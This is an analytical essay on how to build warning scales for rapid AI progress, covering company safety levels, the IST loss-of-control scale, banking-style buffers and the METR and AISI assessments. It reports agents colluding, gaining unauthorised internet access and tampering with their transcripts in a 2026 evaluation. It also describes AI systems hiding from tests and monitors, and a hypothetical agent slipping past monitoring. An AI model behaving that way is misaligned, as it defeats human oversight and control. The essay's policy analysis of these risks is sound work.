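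That uncertainty would exist even without the precautionary safeguards. But once they are in place, a developer has less reason to resolve it, because a finding would not change what it does with its own model and might bring unwelcome attention from customers and regulators. The public still needs the answer, because a government deciding whether to require the same safeguards from every developer cannot base that decision on one company's caution.

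Safeguards adopted provisionally can also become permanent by default. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the ASL-3 measures from Opus 4 if the model proved to be below the threshold. By February 2026 it was promising to maintain or improve them, still without a clear finding on whether the threshold had been crossed. That is probably the right approach for a developer whose models keep getting better. There is good reason for the hazard to be rising here, unlike during the years that American airports spent at orange. But in both cases the level stayed up without anyone learning whether the original concern had been correct.

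A company can take precautions before a threshold is crossed and still publish what it believes. In February 2026 Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its operators' work, similar to the case it would have had to make if the model had crossed the threshold. Readers learned the company's estimate, how unsure it was and what it had done as a precaution, which they could not all have learned from a level alone.

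## Scales and official assessments for AI takeoff, 2024 to December 2026

A developer's safety levels describe its own models, but a takeoff would change the pace of progress across the industry. Three proposals cover the whole industry. The AI Development Readiness Condition (AI-DRC) counts down from 5 to 1, like DEFCON. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, published a six-level loss-of-control scale by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts rules that bank regulators introduced after the 2008 financial crisis. The table applies the three tests for telling an estimate from a posture.

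| Proposal | What would change the level | Who decides | What a change requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-DRC | Progress in AI, from its early stages (5) to imminent threats (1) | Nobody named | Safety measures, left unspecified |
| IST scale | Misbehaviour by AI systems: where it occurs, how often and with what harm | No official owner; IST plans to monitor the risk | Nothing |
| Mehta's system | Growth in the power, autonomy and reach of leading models, and their test results | A government coordinator | More safety work and tighter limits on models |

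Despite its name, AI-DRC is an estimate of threat. It is only a sketch and describes just the two ends of its scale, so two experts who agreed about every fact could still choose different tiers. A minister would also not know what to do at AI-DRC 3, since it lacks the orders that a general has at DEFCON 3. The proposal leaves these details to the researchers and world leaders who would refine the system before adopting it.

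### Warning levels for loss of control

Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors took their method from intelligence agencies, which list the signs of a coming threat and watch for them. Their list has seven behaviours: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing an unintended goal in new situations, and drifting from intended behaviour over time. The level depends on what people have observed.

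| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the behaviours observed |
| 1 | Observed only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same behaviour |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more behaviours in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections do not work, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

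These levels estimate threat. A rise in level does not require anyone to act, although the scale's designers hope organisations will agree on responses before systems cross critical thresholds. By February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had found all seven behaviours in products as well as in experiments, which rules out levels 0 and 1.

Choosing among the higher levels is harder. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, described in the GovAI paper on intelligence explosions, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposedly isolated from one another coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. This happened during an evaluation, which suggests level 1, but it also combined several of the listed behaviours, included an attempt at concealment and affected a real company, which suggests level 4. The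 definition of level 4 also doesn't specify whether a case must meet all four conditions or just one.

Another difficulty is that some of the listed behaviours hide the evidence needed to set a level. Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors cite research in which AI systems changed their behaviour when they detected a test, and concealed their reasoning from the tools researchers use to examine it. Volcanoes, by contrast, do not react to being monitored. A low level on this scale could mean either that AI systems were safe or that they were good at concealment.

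The scale is a poor measure of takeoff because it tracks loss-of-control incidents, not the pace of AI research. If a company's agents tripled that pace and always followed instructions, the level would stay at 0. Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors expect loss of control to emerge gradually, which would give a scale based on incidents time to provide a warning. A takeoff could shorten that time, so a government would want to know about it before the incidents began.

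### Safety buffers modelled on banking

Bank regulators worry about dangers that build up across many companies at once. Lending often grows fastest shortly before a crisis, when each bank may look healthy on its own. The international Basel III rules therefore let regulators make banks hold more capital during a credit boom, as a buffer against losses, and relax the requirement later. Regulators are guided by a published statistic, the credit-to-GDP gap, which measures how far the ratio of lending to GDP has risen above its usual level.

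Mehta proposes an equivalent for the AI systems that companies use internally, which is where a takeoff would probably begin. The first step is to score each model's potential for damage:

effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R.

C is the effective computing power used to train the model. A is its autonomy and R its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the value for the most autonomous or most widely deployed model in the industry. A model with a C of 100, an A of 0.8 and an R of 0.5 scores 40. If its developer disconnects it from most other systems and R falls to 0.05, its score drops to 4. The score therefore reflects the danger that remains after some safeguards. Mehta sets a minimum value of R for powerful models so that an isolated one does not look harmless.

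The Capability Surge Index tracks how quickly the total of these scores is rising across the most important AI companies. It also includes two faster signals: whether models cross preset danger thresholds, and how quickly AI agents improve on standard tests.

A buffer in this system is extra safety work or a tighter limit, such as an independent audit, isolation from networks or a cap on how fast a company may deploy a model. Each model's buffer depends partly on the model's damage score, how consistently it behaves safely under pressure, and how long experts have spent trying to make it misbehave. An hour of this testing with full access to the model's internals counts five times as much as an hour with only a customer's access, though Mehta describes these weights as placeholders.

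The coordinator then uses the index to help decide how much to raise or lower buffers across the industry. The coordinator makes the final decision but must respond to the index publicly, and would have to explain leaving the buffers unchanged after a jump. This arrangement is called "guided discretion". The system therefore combines a numerical estimate, a posture, and a partly discretionary rule for setting the posture from the estimate. The rule can work faster for sudden jumps, because a model that crosses a declared danger threshold can trigger tighter controls at once.

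The index has a flaw as a measure of takeoff because it scores autonomy and reach relative to the industry leader. If every company gave its agents twice as much freedom, the autonomy scores would not change. A takeoff might advance every company's models together in this way. Growth in C would show some of that change, and the two faster signals would have to show the rest. Mehta considers the relative scoring an advantage because the scale moves with the industry.

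The plan also lacks legal backing. Mehta suggests that two US agencies could share the coordinator's job in a voluntary pilot, but neither has the power to require reports of AI incidents. Nobody has yet tested whether the buffers would work, and Mehta proposes exercises to test them.

### Evidence about the pace of AI research

Most of the evidence available for estimating takeoff comes from AI companies themselves. The best known is Anthropic's figure that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reported that AI played a substantial part in more than 90% of Anthropic's research, but that the company had not recorded a fully autonomous process for developing a new model. Anthropic acknowledged in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that it used its own models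 to rate the work.

The share of work AI does is not a measure of how much faster the work gets done. If AI did 26% of a project instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the project would finish about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with much of the remaining work, or smaller, if people spend the time saved checking its work.

OpenAI instead reports that each of its researchers directs AI agents that do, on average, the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour working days every day, up from about half a day at the start of 2026. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, running the agents in September would have cost about twice what the company paid its researchers in salaries. These figures show how heavily OpenAI relies on agents, but not how many of the agents' hours were useful. The GovAI paper notes that GPT-6 still failed some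 research debugging tasks that experienced people could complete in hours or days.

In September, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. On 5 November, METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI models, published an analysis based on evidence from Anthropic's internal systems. According to Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, METR found that AI capabilities had improved twice as fast in 2026 as in the previous year and a half. METR attributed almost all of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

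If METR is right, the research itself must have more than doubled in speed. Linch points out that progress also depends on computing power and data, which AI assistance does not directly supply, and that the easiest discoveries come first. If, for example, doubling the speed of research makes overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast, research would have to go four times as fast to double the pace of progress.

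This is the strongest evidence so far that the feedback loop has started, but doubling the pace falls well short of an intelligence explosion. It turns two years of progress into one, not into a few months. Part of the evidence is redacted, so outsiders cannot check why METR gave AI nearly all the credit. Linch strongly believes that AI companies are unlikely to handle the process safely by default.

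Public tests are becoming less useful as an alternative. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models had already reached that limit. A government that relied on this measure could miss a takeoff because the test no longer registered improvement.

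Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has a similar measure for cybersecurity. It found that the length of the tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. At the first rate the length nearly triples in a year, and at the second it grows more than fivefold. The strongest models released since February have improved faster still. But models can become much better at breaking into computers without becoming equally good at AI research.

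### What the September 2026 paper wants reported

The GovAI paper has 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper judged that the productivity gains from automation were not yet high enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, though newer systems were probably approaching that level. Whether an explosion would follow depends partly on what economists call the returns to research effort, r.

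Suppose AI systems did all AI research. Better software would enlarge the research workforce, but each further improvement would take more work than the last. If total research effort doubles, the efficiency of the software doubles r times. In the simplest model, extra researchers never duplicate one another's work, and the workforce grows in proportion to the software's efficiency, S. It follows that

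pace of progress ∝ S^(1 − 1/r).

When r equals 1, the exponent is zero and the pace stays constant. Progress slows down if r is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1. Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates the paper uses, found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. In this model, the pace doubles when software becomes about four times as efficient if r is 1.9, but only when it becomes 64 times as efficient if r is 1.2.

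The 22 authors calculate that if r stayed at the estimated levels and nothing else slowed progress, it would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation. However, the estimates rest on limited data, and a shortage of computing power might slow progress. Nobody has settled whether the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the size of the largest models. If it does, the available data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion.

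Companies hold much of the missing evidence, and they use new systems internally before releasing them. The paper therefore proposes that governments consider requiring standard reports, to officials and outside auditors, on three subjects:

- **The likelihood of an explosion.** Companies would report how far computing power, data, slow processes and hard-to-automate tasks limit progress. They would also show how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, which would allow better estimates of r.
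- **Its onset.** Reports would cover the share of research contributions that AI systems produce, and the pace of progress, for example in the efficiency of algorithms.
- **Oversight.** Companies would explain how they decide to use AI systems more widely in their own research, how they supervise them and where the systems affect important decisions. They would also report internal incidents.

The first two subjects provide evidence for estimating takeoff. The third concerns how well a company could control a takeoff, so it would help a government decide what protection it needs. Keeping them separate would avoid mistaking a fast company with good supervision for a slow one.

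Reports from companies still need checking. The paper suggests governments could place inspectors inside AI companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at reactors. Governments would also need to pay people who can judge the evidence. The US counterpart to AISI has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

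The paper also lists possible responses, including a way to pause particular research workloads and a limit on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. It does not specify what evidence would trigger each response, so the plan has material for an estimate and a posture but no rule for mapping one to the other. The paper also warns that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except one it favours.

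### The AI Security Institute's letter

In an official assessment on 29 November 2026, AISI's directors warned the British government about AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). AISI had studied advanced models for three years and also looked at data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations.

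The main conclusion was that AI could outpace people's ability to supervise and control it if development continued as it was going, though AISI stressed that this was "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the letter also described AI that improves itself without human involvement as having come "a lot closer in recent months".

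Inc. Russia reported that AISI thought progress might accelerate substantially as early as 2027, but did not know when or by how much. Shortages of computing power and training data could slow progress, and so could AI's difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. AISI acknowledged that many of its figures came from the developers' own assessments. It also warned that partial automation could be dangerous. If AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to check them with other AI systems, and mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

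AISI was more definite about safety. It wrote that current techniques have "significant limitations" and that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". No known method could fully ensure that models act as their developers intend, according to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a German summary of the letter. AISI could be confident in these claims while very unsure how fast AI would improve, because they concern what researchers can currently demonstrate.

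The warning gives no probability. "Could" might mean a 3% chance or a 60% chance, and a minister using the cost-loss rule would need to know which was closer. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had good reason not to invent a precise number, but a rough range would have shown how uncertain it was. AISI's *Technical primer*, published with the letter on 30 November, adds that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

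### The Prime Minister's response

Burnham told a parliamentary committee about the letter on 30 November. He read out AISI's conclusion, including its uncertainty, but also said the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point", which is a firmer claim. WSOC-TV attributed the words "has come a lot closer" to Burnham, while The Straits Times attributed them to the letter. Readers can easily lose track of which parts came from the analysts when a politician repeats an estimate while arguing for action.

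His proposals were about what governments and companies should do. He wanted them to accept that humans must always remain in control of AI, and he set out four "guardrails":

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

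Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" based on them, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and asked the companies to be transparent and work with AISI.

Other measures addressed cyberattacks. Burnham ordered a review of every department's defences after a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he believed AI had enabled. A bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These precautions would be useful even if AI progress slowed, so they aren't evidence that the government expects a takeoff.

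None of the proposals has a level or a trigger, so if AISI wrote again in six months with much stronger evidence of acceleration, the government could not use them to decide which further step to take. AISI thinks progress could accelerate in 2027, but the leaders' summit where Burnham hopes to agree the compact is not until November of that year. He acknowledged that the world could not wait that long.

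AISI will produce something sooner. 10 Downing Street promised details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Inc. Russia describes them as voluntary drafts on monitoring advanced models, making automated research more transparent and managing risk. AISI will therefore help design the response as well as estimate the danger. It has the expertise for both, but once companies have reorganised their work around its standards, it may find it harder to report that a takeoff has become less likely.

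On the day Burnham spoke, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. The delay is a change of posture, and outsiders cannot tell from it whether Anthropic had raised its estimate of the danger or had found that its safeguards needed more work.

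## Choosing between an estimate, a posture and a pair for AI takeoff

AISI's letter gave the public only an estimate of takeoff, and Amodei's six-week delay, announced the next day, was only a posture. Designers could build a takeoff scale to give an estimate, a posture, or both as a pair.

### The case for an estimate

People who agree about the chance of a takeoff may still need to respond differently. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", generalists with strong records on other questions, how likely AI progress was to run at three times its earlier pace during some two-year period before 2029. The specialists' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

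The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling within a year. For every event, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the specialists' was above 18%. Asking both groups to assume a tripled pace did not close the gap.

The cost-loss rule shows why this matters. Let p be the chance of a tripled pace, and q the chance that a tripled pace would then cause a loss L. A measure that costs C and would prevent the loss is worth taking when

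pq > C/L, that is, when p > C/(qL).

Suppose inspectors inside AI companies cost a thousandth of the loss they would prevent. A government that puts q at 20% should send them in once p passes 0.5%, but one that puts q at 0.5% should wait until p passes 20%. Both governments could use the same published estimate of p. A posture scale with one fixed value of p for sending inspectors in could suit only one of them.

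An estimate can also help people who are not involved in the response. A safety researcher choosing between a three-year project and a six-month one needs to know how soon AI might change the field, not what a ministry has told its inspectors to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that uncertainty about acceleration creates "extreme planning challenges" for policymakers and institutions, because decades of progress could happen in years.

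Forecasters can check an estimate afterwards and learn from its errors. Epoch AI, a research organisation, checked 421 people's predictions about AI progress in 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, whereas METR put it at about 2 times at Anthropic.

However, one forecast a year is too few to judge a forecaster by. Even if the true chance of a takeoff were 30% a year, there would be a one-in-six chance of five years without one, and a forecaster who had said 10% each time would look right. Whoever sets the estimate should also forecast smaller things, such as next quarter's test scores, to build a track record faster.

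### The case for a posture

A posture scale would work better if AI progress speeds up. At three times the old pace, a committee that meets every three months would have to catch up on what used to be nine months of progress at each meeting. At ten times the old pace, it would have to catch up on two and a half years' worth.

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, imagine a company whose newest AI system speeds up its research tenfold. Some employees fear for national security but don't know whom in government to contact. The paper recommends response plans with agreed triggers, and regular drills. Officials need specific orders to rehearse in a drill, such as disconnecting a research cluster, and an estimate such as a 30% chance that progress will triple doesn't give them any.

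Governments can also agree on a posture without agreeing on the odds. In lectures republished by 80,000 Hours, Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, argued that there is no reference class for an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, so any probability is a subjective opinion. He thinks a takeover would be roughly as likely as not if AI were developed as fast as possible. He also thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security and institutions to slow down sharply later. Someone who thought a takeover only a tenth as likely could still support the cheaper of those preparations.

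A posture is also easier to verify than an estimate. An inspector can check whether a company has stopped a training run, but not whether its chief scientist believes the chance of a takeoff is 30%. But outsiders can't verify the reason for a posture, so they may mistake a precaution for evidence of a takeoff.

### The case for a pair

With paired scales, a government could publish a worrying estimate before deciding how to respond, and a developer could act on a suspicion without claiming to have confirmed it. The researcher with the three-year project could use the estimate and ignore the posture.

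A pair takes more work to run because each scale needs an owner, and the owners need a rule for mapping one scale to the other. The estimate could also reach its top level without anyone responding. A fused scale would make that less likely, but fused scales work at nuclear reactors because operators have measurable triggers and governments have accepted the responses in advance. Neither condition yet holds for an AI takeoff.

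### How a takeoff would test each design

The companies that the scale would judge hold most of the evidence. METR's investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic could redact anything not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but readers still could not check its verdict.

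An estimate scale would have the same weakness, and a company that disliked its level could refuse access the next time. A posture scale needs less cooperation once a posture is in force, because inspectors can see that work has stopped, but whoever orders the posture still needs evidence before doing so. GovAI finds that current reporting laws either do not adequately cover AI that companies use internally or do not specify what companies should measure. All three designs would therefore work better with new legal powers.

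Indicators of AI progress also give conflicting results, and some reach their ceiling. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model told METR that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Yet the company's benchmark scores were rising only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four measures of AI capability it examined. The fourth used a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

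A posture that changed at a set test score would depend heavily on which test its designers picked. People estimating a probability can weigh tests against one another and drop one that no longer registers improvement, but this freedom also makes it easier for them to favour a convenient answer.

A third difficulty is that nobody has seen an AI takeoff, whereas volcanologists have records of past eruptions. Models fill part of this gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which AI progress keeps accelerating, without any growth in staff or computing power, if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%.

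In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation from existing data, they find that the condition is met if each extra point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities makes AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising. Whoever maintains an estimate can track this figure, but cannot tell from it how often a reading of 12% would lead to a takeoff. Designers of a posture scale also lack this information, so they have to guess how many false alarms each trigger will cause.

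Rivals may also react to a raised level. News that one company's research is accelerating could encourage others to copy its methods. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions partly by arguing that the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A visible pause might persuade competitors to pause too, or give them a chance to catch up. When Amodei called for slower development in September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. Companies can support a slowdown without slowing down themselves, so their support is weak evidence of how they would behave.

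Mehta adds that if stricter rules start at a threshold, companies may race to cross it before the rules take effect, or hide their progress. With a pair, a government can publish its estimate and negotiate with other countries before it changes its posture. The estimate might still encourage a race, but the government would not have to choose between withholding it and imposing stricter rules immediately. A pair therefore seems better for a scale that many organisations would use. A posture ladder could be enough for a company that only needs to direct its own staff.

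### An illustrative pair

The scheme below is an illustration with invented numbers. Its four estimate levels depend on the probability that the pace of AI progress over the next year will be at least three times its recent pace, given the protective measures now in force. The estimate levels have numbers and the postures have names, to make them harder to confuse.

| Estimate level | Probability of a tripled pace | Developer's default posture | Government's default posture |
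|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 5% | Routine | Watching |
| 2 | 5% to 20% | Guarded | Ready |
| 3 | Over 20%, up to 50% | Restricted | Ready |
| 4 | Over 50% | Paused | Intervening |

| Posture | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Developer: routine | Report research indicators to the estimate's owner every month |
| Developer: guarded | Have outside evaluators test each new model before staff use it for AI research |
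| Developer: restricted | Cap the computing power that AI agents use for research, and have a person approve each large experiment |
| Developer: paused | Stop automated research and the training of more capable models, except for safety work |
| Government: watching | Read the companies' reports and rehearse the emergency plan once a year |
| Government: ready | Place inspectors in the leading companies and keep an emergency team on call |
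| Government: intervening | Use legal powers to limit automated research, and seek matching limits abroad |

Each posture above the first adds to the ones before it. A developer or government may depart from its default in either direction, but within seven days it must publish its reasons and what evidence would change its mind. This resembles the guided discretion that bank regulators use.

"Recent pace" needs a fixed baseline, such as METR's comparison period of March 2024 to October 2025. If the estimate's owner instead compared each coming year with the one before, the pace could double every year, and so be eight times as fast after three years, without the scale ever registering a tripling. Anthropic's pace is already about 1.9 times the pace in METR's comparison period, so it would reach three times that pace if it rose by a further factor of about 1.6. If the baseline were the past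 year, a tripling would mean nearly six times the pace in METR's comparison period.

The owner also needs a unit of progress. The 2025 survey used "effective compute", which is how much more computing power older methods would have needed to match a newer model. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms are twice as efficient, that counts as a fourfold gain. No single test can fairly compare models of very different ability, so the survey's definition relied on an imaginary panel of experts who would judge the models' economic value. A scale in actual use would need to convene such a panel. Even with this definition, some survey participants seem to have understood the question differently.

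The level would not show why progress was fast. If companies tripled the pace by buying far more chips, the estimate would rise even though AI was doing no more of the research. The owner should therefore publish AI's share of any acceleration alongside the level. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes METR's guess that AI caused "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration at Anthropic.

### Three cases

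Suppose new evidence leads the estimate's owner to raise the probability from 35% to 60%. The level rises from 3 to 4, and the government's default becomes "intervening", but ministers stay at "ready". They explain that a limit at home would send the research abroad, and that they expect to agree a joint limit with another government within three weeks. They promise to act alone if the talks fail.

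That is a legitimate reason for holding a posture, and it doesn't change the estimate. Under a fused scale, ministers who wanted three more weeks would have had to argue that the danger was smaller. But a government could publish one vague explanation after another until people stopped taking level 4 seriously. Parliament could guard against this by requiring a vote on any departure lasting more than a month. If ministers disbelieve the 60%, they should publish their own figure so that people can later compare the two.

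In the second case, the estimate is 12%, or level 2, and a developer is at "guarded". Its staff discover that their monitoring missed an agent that had gained access to systems it was not supposed to use. They don't know whether this has happened before. The developer moves to "restricted" as a precaution.

The estimate should not rise automatically, because a monitoring failure is not evidence that AI research is getting faster. But rivals who see only the new posture may suspect a breakthrough and speed up. The public notice should therefore give the type of reason, in this case a weak safeguard, while the technical details go privately to the estimate's owner. Keeping the details private would protect the kind of information Anthropic redacted, and inspectors could check that the stated reason was true. The notice should also give a date by which the developer will report its findings,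 so that the precaution does not become permanent by default.

In the third case, the estimated probability of a tripled pace reaches 60% and the leading developers pause. The pause lowers the probability to 4%, which is level 1, where the default posture is "routine". If the developers followed the default, they would resume work, the probability would return to about 60% and they would have to pause again.

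During any pause, the owner should therefore also publish what the probability would be if the pause ended. A reader who saw only the 4% would wonder why the pause was continuing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group outside government, already makes this distinction. It expects an AI system that can take over AI research to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

Even the second figure is a poor guide to when a pause should end, because there is no reason to expect it to fall during the pause. A pause delays fast progress, but companies may keep buying chips. However, q, the chance that fast progress would do serious harm, can fall during a pause. Developers should resume when they can show that their safeguards would cope with fast progress. Gruetzemacher (2026) similarly argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that if an AI system has escaped human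 control, relaxing the measures that contain it before removing the threat restores the original danger.

The second figure also cannot be scored while the pause lasts, since nobody will see what would have happened without it. The first figure has a related problem, because the owner based it on the measures then in force. If those measures change during the year, the owner should cancel the forecast and issue a new one, rather than claim credit for a takeoff that a pause prevented.

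### Which steps could be automatic

Gruetzemacher divides emergency measures into circuit-breakers and escalation. A circuit-breaker acts automatically and resets quickly, like the rule that halts US share trading when prices plunge. It suits accidents, such as AI systems interacting faster than people can follow. Escalation is for an AI system working against its operators. Someone with authority approves each step, and the measures stay in place until checks confirm that the system is contained. The most drastic measures, such as shutting down power grids, are generally unsuitable for automatic triggers because a false alarm would itself be disastrous.

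Whether to automate a response depends on the cost of a false alarm and the cost of waiting. Suppose that one alarm in ten is real, that isolating a research cluster needlessly costs $10 million, and that waiting for a committee in a real emergency costs $1 billion. An automatic cut-off would then lose an average of $9 million per alarm through false alarms, but save an average of $100 million by avoiding delay. A needless national shutdown of AI data centres might cost $50 billion, which averages $45 billion per alarm. Automating the shutdown would be worthwhile only if waiting for a decision in a real emergency cost more than $450 billion.

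The estimate level is a bad trigger for a disruptive automatic step. If moving from 50% to 51% stopped an industry, the owner would know this when choosing the number and come under the same kind of pressure as WHO in 2009. Measured events are safer triggers. In the illustrative scheme, a developer's cut-off could operate whenever monitoring failed or an agent reached the internet without permission, whatever the estimate. Less disruptive steps, such as more frequent reports, could follow the estimate automatically. Ministers should decide on national limits themselves.

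Companies may manipulate any trigger they help to measure. Banks that calculated their own risks chose favourable assumptions, so the latest Basel rules do not let a bank's own figure fall below 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. Mehta proposes something similar for AI. Standard tables would be used to score each model, and the company would have to publish its own score beside the standard one. Mehta also favours increasing safeguards gradually over setting one steep threshold that companies could stay just below. To keep up with AI, the measurements would cover weeks or a few quarters instead of the several years that a credit cycle lasts.

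### Who should own the estimate

A developer knows the most about its own research, but it also pays for the response. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with a private version of the same report that METR read. Publicly, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Privately, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

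A reader of the public version would have thought Anthropic was more certain than it was on a question that affected its own obligations, though nothing here shows that the company adjusted its estimate to suit itself. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, later said that from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, it looked as if the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

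A company can also abolish the team that makes its estimates. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), a post for the campaign group ControlAI, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models had reached dangerous thresholds. This was in August, shortly after OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was at Critical.

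An outside research group such as METR has less to lose from a high estimate, but it sees only what a company agrees to show it. A public body with a legal right to the evidence wouldn't depend on companies' consent, but Mehta warns that a government coordinator might use safety reports to monitor companies' capabilities for other purposes, or to punish companies that had fallen out of favour. The proposed protections include legal limits on how officials use the data, court review, and powers that expire unless the legislature renews them. Politicians may also prefer a low estimate. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and a high official estimate would make that policy harder to defend.

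Existing proposals for AI emergencies seldom make anyone responsible for the estimate alone. Wasil and colleagues propose a US government unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, alert national security advisers and coordinate other departments. It would get evidence from resident inspectors, regular interviews with company employees and a staffed hotline. The unit would be well placed to make the estimate, but it would also help run the response. Mehta's coordinator likewise both uses the index of AI progress and sets the safeguards. Gruetzemacher's framework excludes detection, so it makes no one responsible for the estimate, although its most drastic measures require the highest political authority. GovAI doesn't specify who would decide that there was enough evidence to activate an emergency plan.

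Wasil and colleagues' plan would need only a small change to fit a pair. One office could keep the inspectors' evidence, the forecasts and the duty to alert ministers, while another coordinated the response. The forecasting office would resemble JTAC, which sets Britain's terrorism threat level without deciding how sites protect themselves. It should publish on fixed dates, so that nobody can delay a rise until after an election or a company's share sale, and it should include dissenting estimates. Averaging the 2025 survey's two medians would give 14% and hide that one group thought a tripled pace more than twice as likely as the other did.
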